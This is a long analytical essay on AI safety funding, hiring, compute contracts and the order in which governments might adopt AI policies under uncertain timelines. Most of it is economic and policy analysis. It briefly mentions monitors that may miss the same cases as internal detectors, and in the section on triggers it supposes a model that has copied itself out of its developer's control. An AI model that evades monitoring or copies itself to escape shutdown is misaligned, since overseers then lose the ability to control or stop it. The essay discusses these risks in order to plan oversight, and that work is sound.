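The practical limit on safety funding now seems to be the number of people who can find and assess projects. A May recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and that for each grantmaker the organisation doesn't hire, millions go unspent for another year. This puzzled one reader, who could name five organisations that could each use another \$10 million.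 The reply was that some groups could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, while others were waiting for someone to assess them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project working on them.

The 2022 model assumed that a dollar buys the same amount of work in any year, apart from changes in the price of influence. If funders first need to create the projects, money spent in the early years achieves less, and the best schedule has spending rise over time. This supports spending heavily now to build the capacity to use more money later, but it does little to justify holding the rest until a better forecast arrives.

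### What a better forecast is worth to a funder

Cook later extended the model to a funder who is unsure which of two timelines is right. The median date for AGI is 2027 in the short timeline and 2039 in the medium one. The table shows the chance of success, after discounting, under the best schedule for each.

| True timeline | Funder planned for short | Funder planned for medium | Gain from having the right plan |
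|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary gives a gain of 40 percent for a funder who moves from near-certainty in the medium timeline to the short one, and 20 percent for the reverse. The two percentages seem to be swapped, because the worked figures show a larger gain for moving from short to medium, and Cook concludes that better forecasts help most when someone is already convinced of short timelines.

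A funder who plans for the short timeline spends most of its capital in a few years. If AGI comes later, it no longer has that money or the growth it would have earned. A funder who plans for the medium timeline already spends quite fast, at about 12 percent a year, so it would be partly prepared if AGI came early.

In this model, wrongly planning for early arrival loses 0.045, while wrongly planning for the medium timeline loses 0.035. A funder limited to these two schedules should therefore choose the fast one only if the short timeline is more than 56 percent likely. Cook ran a second version in which a team chooses between building up its abilities and using them for immediate work, and the threshold there is 77 percent. The foundation's threshold is much lower, at 25 percent, mainly because its early plan was assumed to remain useful and to leave it able to act later.

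Both versions probably exaggerate the harm of running out of money, since they leave out later funders. If the Anthropic founders keep their promise, other people will have money for safety research in 2035 even if today's funders have spent everything. A team that has neglected its own training can't count on outside help in the same way.

In Cook's model, a funder whose beliefs shift by less than 10 percentage points between the two timelines gains almost nothing from a new plan. The funder can adjust its spending rate smoothly, and the chance of success barely changes near the best rate. The loss from a slightly wrong plan grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of 10 points causes about a hundredth of the loss that an error of 100 does.

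This limits what a funder should pay for forecasting. If it considers the two timelines equally likely, following the medium schedule gives it a 17.5 percent chance of success. Knowing for certain which timeline is right would raise that to about 19.3 percent. This gain of about a tenth is the most that forecasting could provide, and it would be smaller if the funder already uses a schedule designed for both timelines. Research that moves its estimate of one timeline's probability from 50 to 55 percent is worth almost nothing for this decision.

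A forecast is much more valuable to a funder who is nearly certain about the timeline but might be wrong. In 2022, however, funders were spending less on safety research than was best under either timeline, so they could have increased spending without first deciding which timeline was right.

### A field of specialists

A researcher can't adjust as smoothly as a funder, because each kind of research takes time to learn. Suppose someone has five years to work and needs one year to learn each kind. Specialising leaves them four productive years, while dividing their time between two kinds leaves three. A hundred specialists therefore do a third more work than a hundred people who each split their time, and the field can still cover both timelines if some specialise in each kind.

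The best way to divide people between work aimed at early arrival and work aimed at late arrival depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the earlier example, early arrival has a 30 percent chance and work aimed at it does three times as much good. If doubling the number of people on each kind of work produces 23 percent more of it, a field of 100 should assign about 59 people to early arrival and 41 to late. If each person did the same leverage calculation without looking at the others, all of them would choose early arrival, and the field would achieve about 30 percent less.

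A researcher needs to know which scenario has too few people working on it and where their own skills fit. They also have to accept that they may spend years on a scenario that doesn't happen. Funders can make this easier by judging such work on its quality and on how likely the scenario seemed at the time. Otherwise, the safest career choice is to work on whichever timeline is fashionable.

A field also needs to spread its effort over methods that fail in different ways. Hobbhahn wanted experiments on whether monitors that check a model's output miss the same cases as detectors that check its internals. If they do, funding both gives much less protection than it seems to.

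Public data on how people actually divide their effort is thin. The funder bulletin breaks money down by donor, not by kind of research or by timeline. Four recent grants that Coefficient Giving has described give a partial picture:

| Recipient | Grant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | \$160 million | Rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over \$70 million for two years | Control and related technical work |
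| Epoch AI | \$68 million for three years | Data, benchmarks and the economics of AI |
| A new institute under Jacob Tsimerman | \$10 million to start | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Two of these grants look like bets on having some time left. The \$160 million for Resolution is the largest AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, which says transformative AI may be only a few years away. This is consistent with holding a portfolio of bets on different timelines, though four grants are too few to show whether the balance is right.

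Coefficient Giving divides its own staff in a similar way. It says that one team, led by Claire Zabel, looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon, while teams organised by subject hedge across timelines. By the bulletin's figures, it will supply more than half of this year's money, so a mistake in its view of timelines would affect the whole field. If it published a breakdown of its grants by type of research and the timeline each one suits, researchers could see where they are most needed, and other donors could fill the gaps.

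## Hiring, training and long-term commitments in organisations

Most safety funding pays for people, and choosing whom to hire is also a bet on when AI will arrive. A trainee who needs two years to become useful is a good hire if AI arrives in 2035 and may be a bad one if it arrives in 2028. Training programmes, leases and computers carry the same risk, because the organisation pays from the start and AI may arrive before it sees the benefit.

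### Experienced staff or trainees

Suppose a group that tests AI models has \$2 million a year for new researchers. It can hire four experienced people at \$500,000 each or ten trainees at \$200,000 each. The group measures work in researcher-years, and one researcher-year is the work an experienced person who knows the job does in a year. These numbers are invented.

| Per person, in researcher-years | Experienced | Trainee |
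|---|---|---|
| Work done in year 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Work done in year 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Work done in each later year | 1 | 0.8 |
| Senior colleagues' time used, years 1 and 2 | 0.1 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Senior colleagues' time used, later years | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Cost of undoing the hire if AI comes early | 0 | 0.2 |

The last row assumes that if AI arrives early, it takes over the tasks the trainees were learning, and the group has to lay them off. Severance pay and managers' time come to 0.2 researcher-years per trainee. The experienced staff move to other roles.

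If AI arrives after two years, the trainees have done 6 researcher-years of work but used up 6 researcher-years of their colleagues' time, so their net contribution is zero. Letting them go takes another 2 researcher-years. The experienced staff have added 6.2 by then. If AI arrives late, the trainees add 28 researcher-years and the experienced staff 20.6, counting only six years of work because people eventually move on.

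Hiring trainees therefore loses 8.2 researcher-years if AI comes early, and hiring experienced staff loses 7.4 if it comes late. The group should hire experienced people if the chance of early arrival is above 7.4/15.6, or 47 percent. This threshold assumes that a year of work is equally valuable in both cases. If work is three times as valuable when AI comes early, the first loss rises to 24.6 and the threshold falls to 7.4/32, or 23 percent. At that threshold, someone who accepts Ord's 20 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would narrowly choose the trainees, and someone who accepts Todd's 40 percent chance for his fast scenario would choose the experienced staff.

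The answer depends heavily on what "early" means. The next table keeps the leverage of three and changes only the date.

| Early arrival means after | Experienced staff add | Trainees add | Hire experienced staff if early arrival is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.2 | −2 | 23% |
| 3 years | 9.8 | 5 | 34% |
| 4 years | 13.4 | 12 | 64% |
| 5 years | 17 | 19 | Never |

The two choices break even a little before four and a half years, so the group can decide without a full forecast. It mainly needs to know how likely AI is to arrive before its trainees have made up for the effort of training them, and how much more the group's work would matter in that case.

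Experienced people are scarce, which weakens the case for waiting to find them. If their posts stay empty for a year, the threshold rises from 23 to 44 percent. Hiring an experienced person from another safety team also leaves a gap there, so the field gains less than the group does. Trainees who would otherwise have worked on something else add to the field's workforce.

A group can have too few senior researchers to take on trainees, whatever AI timeline it expects. Ten trainees need the full time of three senior researchers for two years, so a group with only four would almost stop doing research. It would do better to hire one or two experienced people first and have them train the trainees.

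### Fixed-term contracts, secondments and staged growth

The group can make a hire cheaper to undo. If it gives the trainees two-year contracts, it pays no severance when AI arrives early, and the threshold moves from 23 to 28 percent in the trainees' favour. But the contracts end just as the trainees become productive, and some of them will take better offers. Suppose the group replaces everyone who leaves with a new trainee, who needs another two years. If six of the ten leave, the trainees add 19.6 researcher-years in a late arrival instead of 28, less than the experienced staff would have added. The group has then paid for training that mostly benefits other employers. (If those employers also do safety work, the field loses much less.)

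Secondments, in which another employer lends its staff, bring in experienced people quickly and let them return to that employer afterwards. In this example, a group that needs people for only a year loses no more working time by borrowing them than by hiring permanently. If it needs people for longer and borrows a new set each year, it loses three months to settling in every time. Four borrowed researchers then add 2.6 researcher-years a year, compared with the 3.6 that four permanent staff add from their second year onwards. The people who know how past tests worked also keep leaving. A government institute that borrows staff from the companies it tests also has to worry about whether they are loyal to the institute or to those companies.

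With staged growth, the group might hire five trainees now and five more in two years. If AI arrives early, the group has spent half as much on salaries and has five people to let go instead of ten. Supervision takes the equivalent of two full-time researchers at its peak, down from three. If AI arrives late, the trainees contribute 21 researcher-years instead of 28, a quarter less.

All of these arrangements have drawbacks, so it makes little sense to use them for everything. A group should offer permanent posts for work it will need on almost any timeline, such as running tests and securing its systems, and use short contracts for work that depends on a particular date.

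### Projects that take five years to pay off

Some projects can't produce anything useful for years, however the organisation arranges its contracts. For example, the book in Ord's Forethought essay needs five years, and a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first still leaves it with 80 percent of its expected value.

His list of similar work includes founding an organisation, starting a research field, finishing a PhD and training promising students. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next best.

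The 80 percent figure leaves out leverage, which Ord thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a quick project does three times as much good if AI comes within five years as it does if AI comes later. Its expected value is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times the good it does if AI comes later. The slow project finishes in time only if AI comes later, so to be the better choice it must do more than 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 times as much good as the quick one in that case. Without leverage, the threshold would be 1.25 times.

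The calculation also treats all the value as arriving at the five-year mark. A new institute might instead take five years to build and then do the same amount of good every year. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about twelve years away, so the chance that it hasn't arrived falls from 80 percent in year five to 50 percent in year twelve. If the institute's benefits over those seven years stopped when transformative AI arrived, it would keep roughly 65 percent of their value on average.

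Projects that are not all or nothing lose less than 20 percent. A five-year training programme may have graduates at work after one year, and some of what people learn will still be useful after AI arrives. An organisation should therefore ask when each part of a project starts to produce benefits, and use Ord's figure only for all-or-nothing projects.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more computers

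Little public evidence shows how safety organisations decide how much to grow. Shorter timelines, for instance, are only one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending more. AI companies' purchases of computing capacity are much better documented. Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained how he thinks about them.

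The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying every computer he could get when he expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within a year or two, in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported on in February.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about \$10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach \$100 billion by the end of 2026 and \$1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide in advance how much capacity to have in 2027. He could order \$1 trillion of capacity a year on a five-year contract, for a total of \$5 trillion. But if revenue then reached only \$800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, and he said no hedge could prevent it.

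A fairly small forecasting error would do far more damage than that. If the growth came a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be \$100 billion, a tenth of the annual bill. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be \$250 billion by then.

Patel suspected that this caution suited someone who privately expected powerful AI to take much longer. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but less sure how soon afterwards customers would pay trillions of dollars for it. He thought that might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long. A developer needs to be right about when the revenue will arrive, because it pays for the computers.

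This is a good answer as far as customers are concerned. Patel's best reply was that a company with a country of geniuses could put them to work on its own AI research without waiting for customers. Amodei thought the returns to that would diminish. In his example, a company that went from using half its computing power for research to using 70 percent would have 1.4 times as much for research but get only a slightly better model. He conceded that having far more compute than competitors would bring some gain, but not enough to justify risking the company.

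Amodei therefore sees expecting growth too soon as the worse mistake, which is the opposite of the foundation's position. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s \$900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Under the newsvendor rule, this choice would be right if a unit of unused capacity cost nine times as much as a unit of missing capacity. His talk of bankruptcy suggests the simpler reason that he wants to be almost certain Anthropic can pay its bills. Some other executives in the industry regard buying too little as the greater risk.

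### What happened when demand came early

Anthropic soon made the mistake that Amodei had been more willing to risk, and planned for too little growth. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, when it had planned for tenfold. They roughly tripled over the quarter, while the plan allowed for a 1.8-fold increase. Amodei told a developer conference in May that this was why the company had had "difficulties with compute", according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to rent capacity from Elon Musk, a rival.

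Under that deal, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic pays Musk's company SpaceX \$1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic gets access to as much as \$45 billion of computing, but if demand collapsed it could leave after paying for about three more months, or \$3.75 billion. This flexibility protects the buyer if growth slows. But if growth speeds up and every company wants the same chips, the seller can leave too, and the buyer may lose them when it needs them most.

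Flexible capacity also costs more. Anthropic made an operating loss of \$567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of \$974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a \$63bn chip deal*, reports that computing costs rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, and that about half of the \$9.9 billion bill was for short-term capacity.

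The loss is weaker evidence about the price of flexibility than it looks, though. *Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a passage from the filing that attributes the loss mainly to \$5.0 billion of short-term computing and a \$2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about \$1.4 billion. The extra cost of short-term computing could also account for the whole loss if short-term contracts were only 13 percent more expensive than long-term ones, but the reports don't give the actual difference.

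Having too little computing capacity was therefore expensive but survivable, as far as the accounts show. They don't include the customers Anthropic lost to competitors or the research it didn't have the computers to do. One year of unexpectedly fast growth also doesn't prove that Amodei's caution was right or wrong, since he had to choose before he knew how fast the company would grow. But the outcome fits his view that a company that buys too little capacity pays more for it later, while one that buys far too much may not survive.

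### What Anthropic has committed to

By 2 November, Anthropic had promised to spend about \$895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised this to \$900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes, \$70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and \$451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

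These sums look less reckless when averaged over the years to the end of 2030. They come to about \$106 billion a year, around a tenth of the \$1 trillion a year that Amodei said he couldn't risk. Still, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of \$17 billion is equivalent to \$68 billion a year, slightly less than it must pay in the first twelve months. If it buys no other computing and wants to keep computing costs at 58 percent of revenue, it needs about \$122 billion of revenue in those twelve months, 1.8 times the current rate. That is plausible, since revenue grew by 47 percent in the last quarter alone, but the contracts leave little margin if growth stops.

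A long contract wastes money if the need ends early, while renting year by year costs more if the need lasts. Suppose a computer costs 100 a year on a five-year contract and 125 a year when rented one year at a time. If the company needs it for all five years, renting costs 625 instead of 500, a regret of 125. If the need disappears after one year, the contract still costs 500 when renting would have cost 125, a regret of 375. Renting therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance of the need disappearing after one year is above 125/500, or 25 percent. If renting costs 150 a year, the threshold rises to 42 percent.

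A company can apply this test to one block of capacity at a time. It will almost certainly need the first computers it buys, so it should commit to those. Each further block is more likely than the last to stand idle, so past some point renting is better. The example leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is a reason to commit to less than the thresholds suggest.

Anthropic plans to replace much of its short-term computing capacity with data centres that partners will run for it alone, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute*, puts the rent under the programme's five-year leases at \$125.2 billion. These longer commitments should make each unit of computing cheaper but a fall in demand more dangerous for the company.

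The company has also limited its risk. At the end of September it had \$146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice. It has passed some of the risk to a supplier, Broadcom, which Dina reports has agreed to absorb losses on a \$63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults.

### Long promises paid for with short ones

Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more money than its customers have promised it. It must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of its customers, however, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about \$10.8 billion of future services, or about 1.2% of the commitments Anthropic reported in November. The company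 now shifts part of the risk to customers by offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

A safety group that uses one-year grants to employ permanent staff is in the same position, because it has promised salaries for longer than its donors have promised money. If AI seems to be arriving later than expected and donors lose interest, the group may have to let its trainees go in their second year, after paying for most of their training and before getting much work from them. It can't offer its donors a discount, so it has to keep a reserve, grow more slowly, or ask for longer grants.

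Funders can fix this more easily than the groups can. A funder with many grantees can move money between them when its forecast changes, while a group would struggle to shrink from fourteen people to five. In the hiring example, trainees take nearly four and a half years to overtake the experienced staff, so a funder that wants a group to choose trainees should be ready to support it for about five years. The recent grants to Redwood Research (two years) and Epoch AI (three years) are long enough to pay for experienced staff or to get trainees through their training, but a group that chose trainees would need a renewal before they overtook experienced staff. A funder that doesn't want to promise five years can promise three and agree in advance to pay for winding the group down. The group could then hire for a late AI arrival without its survival depending on the date.

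## In what order to adopt AI policies

Laws take years to prepare, and once they exist, companies and agencies arrange their work around them. A government therefore can't let a law lapse when its forecast changes, the way a foundation can with a grant. So if it can't tell whether AI will arrive early or late, it has to decide which policies to adopt now and which to prepare but hold back.

### Measures for any timeline and measures for short ones

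Jack Clark tried to sort AI policies this way in *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter. Clark co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work at the time. He expected powerful AI to arrive during the current US presidential term, but worried about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right.

Until then he had recommended four things that he thought would help whether AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted outside organisations to measure and test AI, and governments to monitor its effects on the economy. He also wanted more investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions. He added that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or in 2027, and listed three more drastic measures that people might regret if it came late:

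- **Extreme security at AI companies.** This would make theft and sabotage harder, but it would also make work there miserable and slow progress. Companies might later react by dropping strict security.
- **Mandatory outside testing before release.** Clark thought this would be very costly and might provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.
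- **Dramatic warnings.** Demonstrating a specific misuse of AI can win over policymakers. If the misuse never happens, they may ignore the next warning, and the demonstration might also give somebody the idea.

One critic accused Clark of arguing against regulation on the grounds that it might slow technological progress. The critic found this ridiculous from a company founded on not fuelling an AI race. On this view, an AI company can call any rule it dislikes regrettable. Another reader replied that Clark seemed to be asking whether he should take the drastic measures more seriously.

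The reply is right about what Clark wrote, but how he sorted the policies still needs checking. AI companies would bear most of the cost of mandatory testing and extreme security, while other people would pay for much of the no-regret list. Chip factories and power stations are the most doubtful items on that list because they supply the computing power that drives AI progress. A government might regret them if AI arrived early and nobody could control it. Outside evaluation also meets resistance when it is compulsory. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry group NetChoice objects that the bill's audits could put trade secrets at risk.

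A policy's threshold probability, meaning how likely early AI must be for the policy to be worth adopting, is a better test than whether the policy is labeled "no-regret." Suppose mandatory testing would gain 30 points over voluntary testing if AI came early and lose 10 if it came late. A government would regret this policy if AI came late, but should still adopt it if the probability of early AI is above 10/(30 + 10), or 25 percent. A no-regret policy gains something in both cases, so its threshold is zero.

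Adopting the no-regret measures first can also lower the thresholds of the others. If companies are already used to working with experienced auditors, making the tests compulsory might lose only 4 points if AI arrives late. The threshold would then fall to 4/34, or 12 percent.

### Which of these measures governments have taken up

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, outside evaluation is still voluntary. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will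 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Mandatory testing is now central to three federal proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
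| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests even before internal use | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The main provisions Hashim and colleagues describe do not include extreme security.

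Policymakers became alarmed without a staged demonstration. Bullock (2026) dates the change in Washington to April 2026 in *Congress Should Do Something*, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. By September, senators from both parties wanted a vote on an AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Clark had worried about warnings of misuses that might never happen, but this warning was about a model that already existed.

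### A rule for the order

A government can combine Clark's division with the earlier results on option value in four steps:

1. **Adopt no-regret measures now.** They are worth having on any timeline, and some of them make later measures cheaper.
2. **Start slow preparations early.** The government should begin with whatever takes longest, such as training inspectors or writing technical standards, even if other work seems more important.
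3. **Attach costly measures to triggers.** Legislators write the measure in full and pass it, but it takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The law also has to name who decides that the event has occurred.
4. **Set dates for review.** If no trigger has gone off after several years, late arrival has become more likely, and the government might relax some preparations.

The third step needs some arithmetic, because a trigger must go off well before the danger it guards against. Suppose a government wants a measure in force by the time AI can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the measure takes 12 months to put into effect. AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would grow about tenfold in those 12 months, and the trigger should be a horizon of 200 hours. If the evaluators take 16 weeks to report, as METR did with Anthropic's warning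 threshold, the horizon would double once more in that time, so the trigger should be 100 hours, a twentieth of the 2,000-hour level.

Such an early trigger will sometimes be a false alarm, which is acceptable for measures a government can easily reverse, such as extra reporting. For measures with lasting drawbacks, it may be better to shorten the 12 months by preparing in advance than to lower the trigger further.

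The review dates matter because both the tests and the rules go out of date. A draft federal bill would require AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A government could review its own triggers on the same schedule.

### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners already work this way. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues observe that a measure works only up to a certain point. A dyke, for example, protects a town until the sea has risen by some amount. Engineers can estimate that amount even if they disagree about when the sea will reach it. The planners draw the measures on a chart like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one measure to the next. They choose signals to watch, then count back from the point where each measure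 stops working to work out when they must start on the next one.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, protects London on similar principles. The Thames Barrier has been in service since 1982 and will need an upgrade or a replacement this century. The plan calls for a decision between the two by 2040, so that the new defences can be working by 2070, and for land to be kept free for them in the meantime. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators and revises the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

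AI is a harder case than sea-level rise because its capabilities can grow tenfold in a year, whereas the sea rises by millimetres. Nobody has a commercial reason to dispute the tide gauges, but the most informative measurements of AI come from inside the companies that a trigger would restrict. A planner for early AI may also have less than two years between a decision and the point when the policy must be working, compared with the thirty that a planner for the Thames can allow for building a barrier. Counting back from the point of failure works in both cases, and it matters more for AI because there is so little time.

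### If-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, proposed triggers specifically for AI. A company commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if necessary. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help from it.

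This approach is attractive because people don't have to agree about timelines. Those who expect the ability in 2027 get a promise of protection, which those who expect it in 2050 can accept because they don't think it will restrict anything for decades. Someone still has to design and run the tests, but that is a much smaller burden than adopting the protections today.

The largest AI companies had adopted commitments of this kind by 2025, and the results since then are mixed. Anthropic's worked as it should in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had passed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

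Other commitments have become weaker. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. It argued that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors carried on.

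That argument has some force, and it exposes a weakness of any voluntary promise to stop. The company gives up little until the trigger goes off, and then it has the most to lose by stopping, because competitors are close behind. A law could remove much of this problem, at least within one country, by binding every company at once. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a set amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

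### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large AI law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared more than three years later, in July 2024. Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in mid-2026 the EU postponed them. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, six years and seven months after the proposal. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

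Late technical standards caused much of the delay, even though the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect sooner. They weren't in the 2021 proposal, yet they began to apply in August 2025, about a year after the law's publication. The Commission still hasn't requested formal standards for these models and instead points companies to a code of practice. A legislature can evidently save time by accepting less formal guidance at first.

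Congress has been quick to draft AI bills but slow to vote on them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the core of a discussion draft into the original FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

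An AI law can take time to have an effect after it passes. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released their draft in December, would start 18 months after it became law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency needs staff and tools first. It also suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from nothing.

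To illustrate the effect of these delays, take the earlier two-peaked timeline, which puts half the probability between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030 and half between 2036 and 2046. Suppose Congress passes the SAFE AI Act by mid-2027, which would be very fast, and CAISI needs two years to build up its staff. The mid-2027 date and the two-year estimate are both invented.

| What happens | When it works | Chance that AI arrives first |
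|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers only | Mid-2027 | 8% |
| Full rules, and CAISI starts hiring now | Start of 2029 | 33% |
| Full rules, and CAISI starts hiring when the law passes | Mid-2029 | 42% |
| Full rules, and CAISI starts hiring when they apply | Start of 2031 | 50% |
| Rules at the speed of the EU's for high-risk uses | August 2033 | 50% |

All of these would be ready more than two years before the second peak begins. If AI arrives late, rushing has no benefit, and a government can take the time to write better rules. If it arrives early, each month saved before 2030 lowers the chance of being too late by about 1.4 percentage points.

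Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. But in this example, shortening the wait wouldn't help by itself, because CAISI wouldn't be ready any sooner. CAISI would first need money for staff, which Congress could provide in an ordinary budget without waiting for the act to pass. If Congress took 18 months to pass the act, the full rules would start in 2030 at the earliest and miss the first peak completely.

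The emergency powers look much better because the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost as soon as the act became law. But an official can use these powers sensibly only if somebody can tell which model is dangerous, so they also depend on having good testers.

### How triggers fail

A trigger based on a test score stops working when models reach the top of the test, because the score no longer distinguishes a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it. METR's estimate early in 2026 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so with a trigger at 24 hours, the company and the regulator could each have claimed that the evidence supported them. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 suggests solving this by applying the measure once the developer can't rule out that the model has passed the threshold. There will be more false alarms, but the response won't have to wait for a better test.

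Other triggers come too late because they require an emergency. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers are for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

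A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress went further. It would have required the government to prove in court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

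These powers are worth having, but they can't replace earlier triggers. If thieves have already copied a model, or the model has copied itself, shutting it down at the company that built it may achieve little. A court case could also take longer than the emergency.

Finally, the people who would bear the burden of a threshold can renegotiate it as it gets close. Anthropic did this with its promise to stop training. The EU did something similar with the dates in its AI Act, though it had a better excuse, because companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules without the standards that explain them. Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

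No rule can prevent renegotiation entirely, and sometimes the new threshold will be better. But a government can make it harder to change a threshold for the wrong reasons. It can give the decision to an outside body, and require anyone who changes a threshold to publish the reasons and the latest test results at the same time. It can also make the measure take effect automatically unless officials act to stop it, so that people are protected even if officials can't decide.

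### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Supporters of early action say that nobody can build an institution in the middle of a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. It calls this ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict AI development. The agenda favors an eventual halt, but argues that people who don't want one should still want the ability to carry one out.

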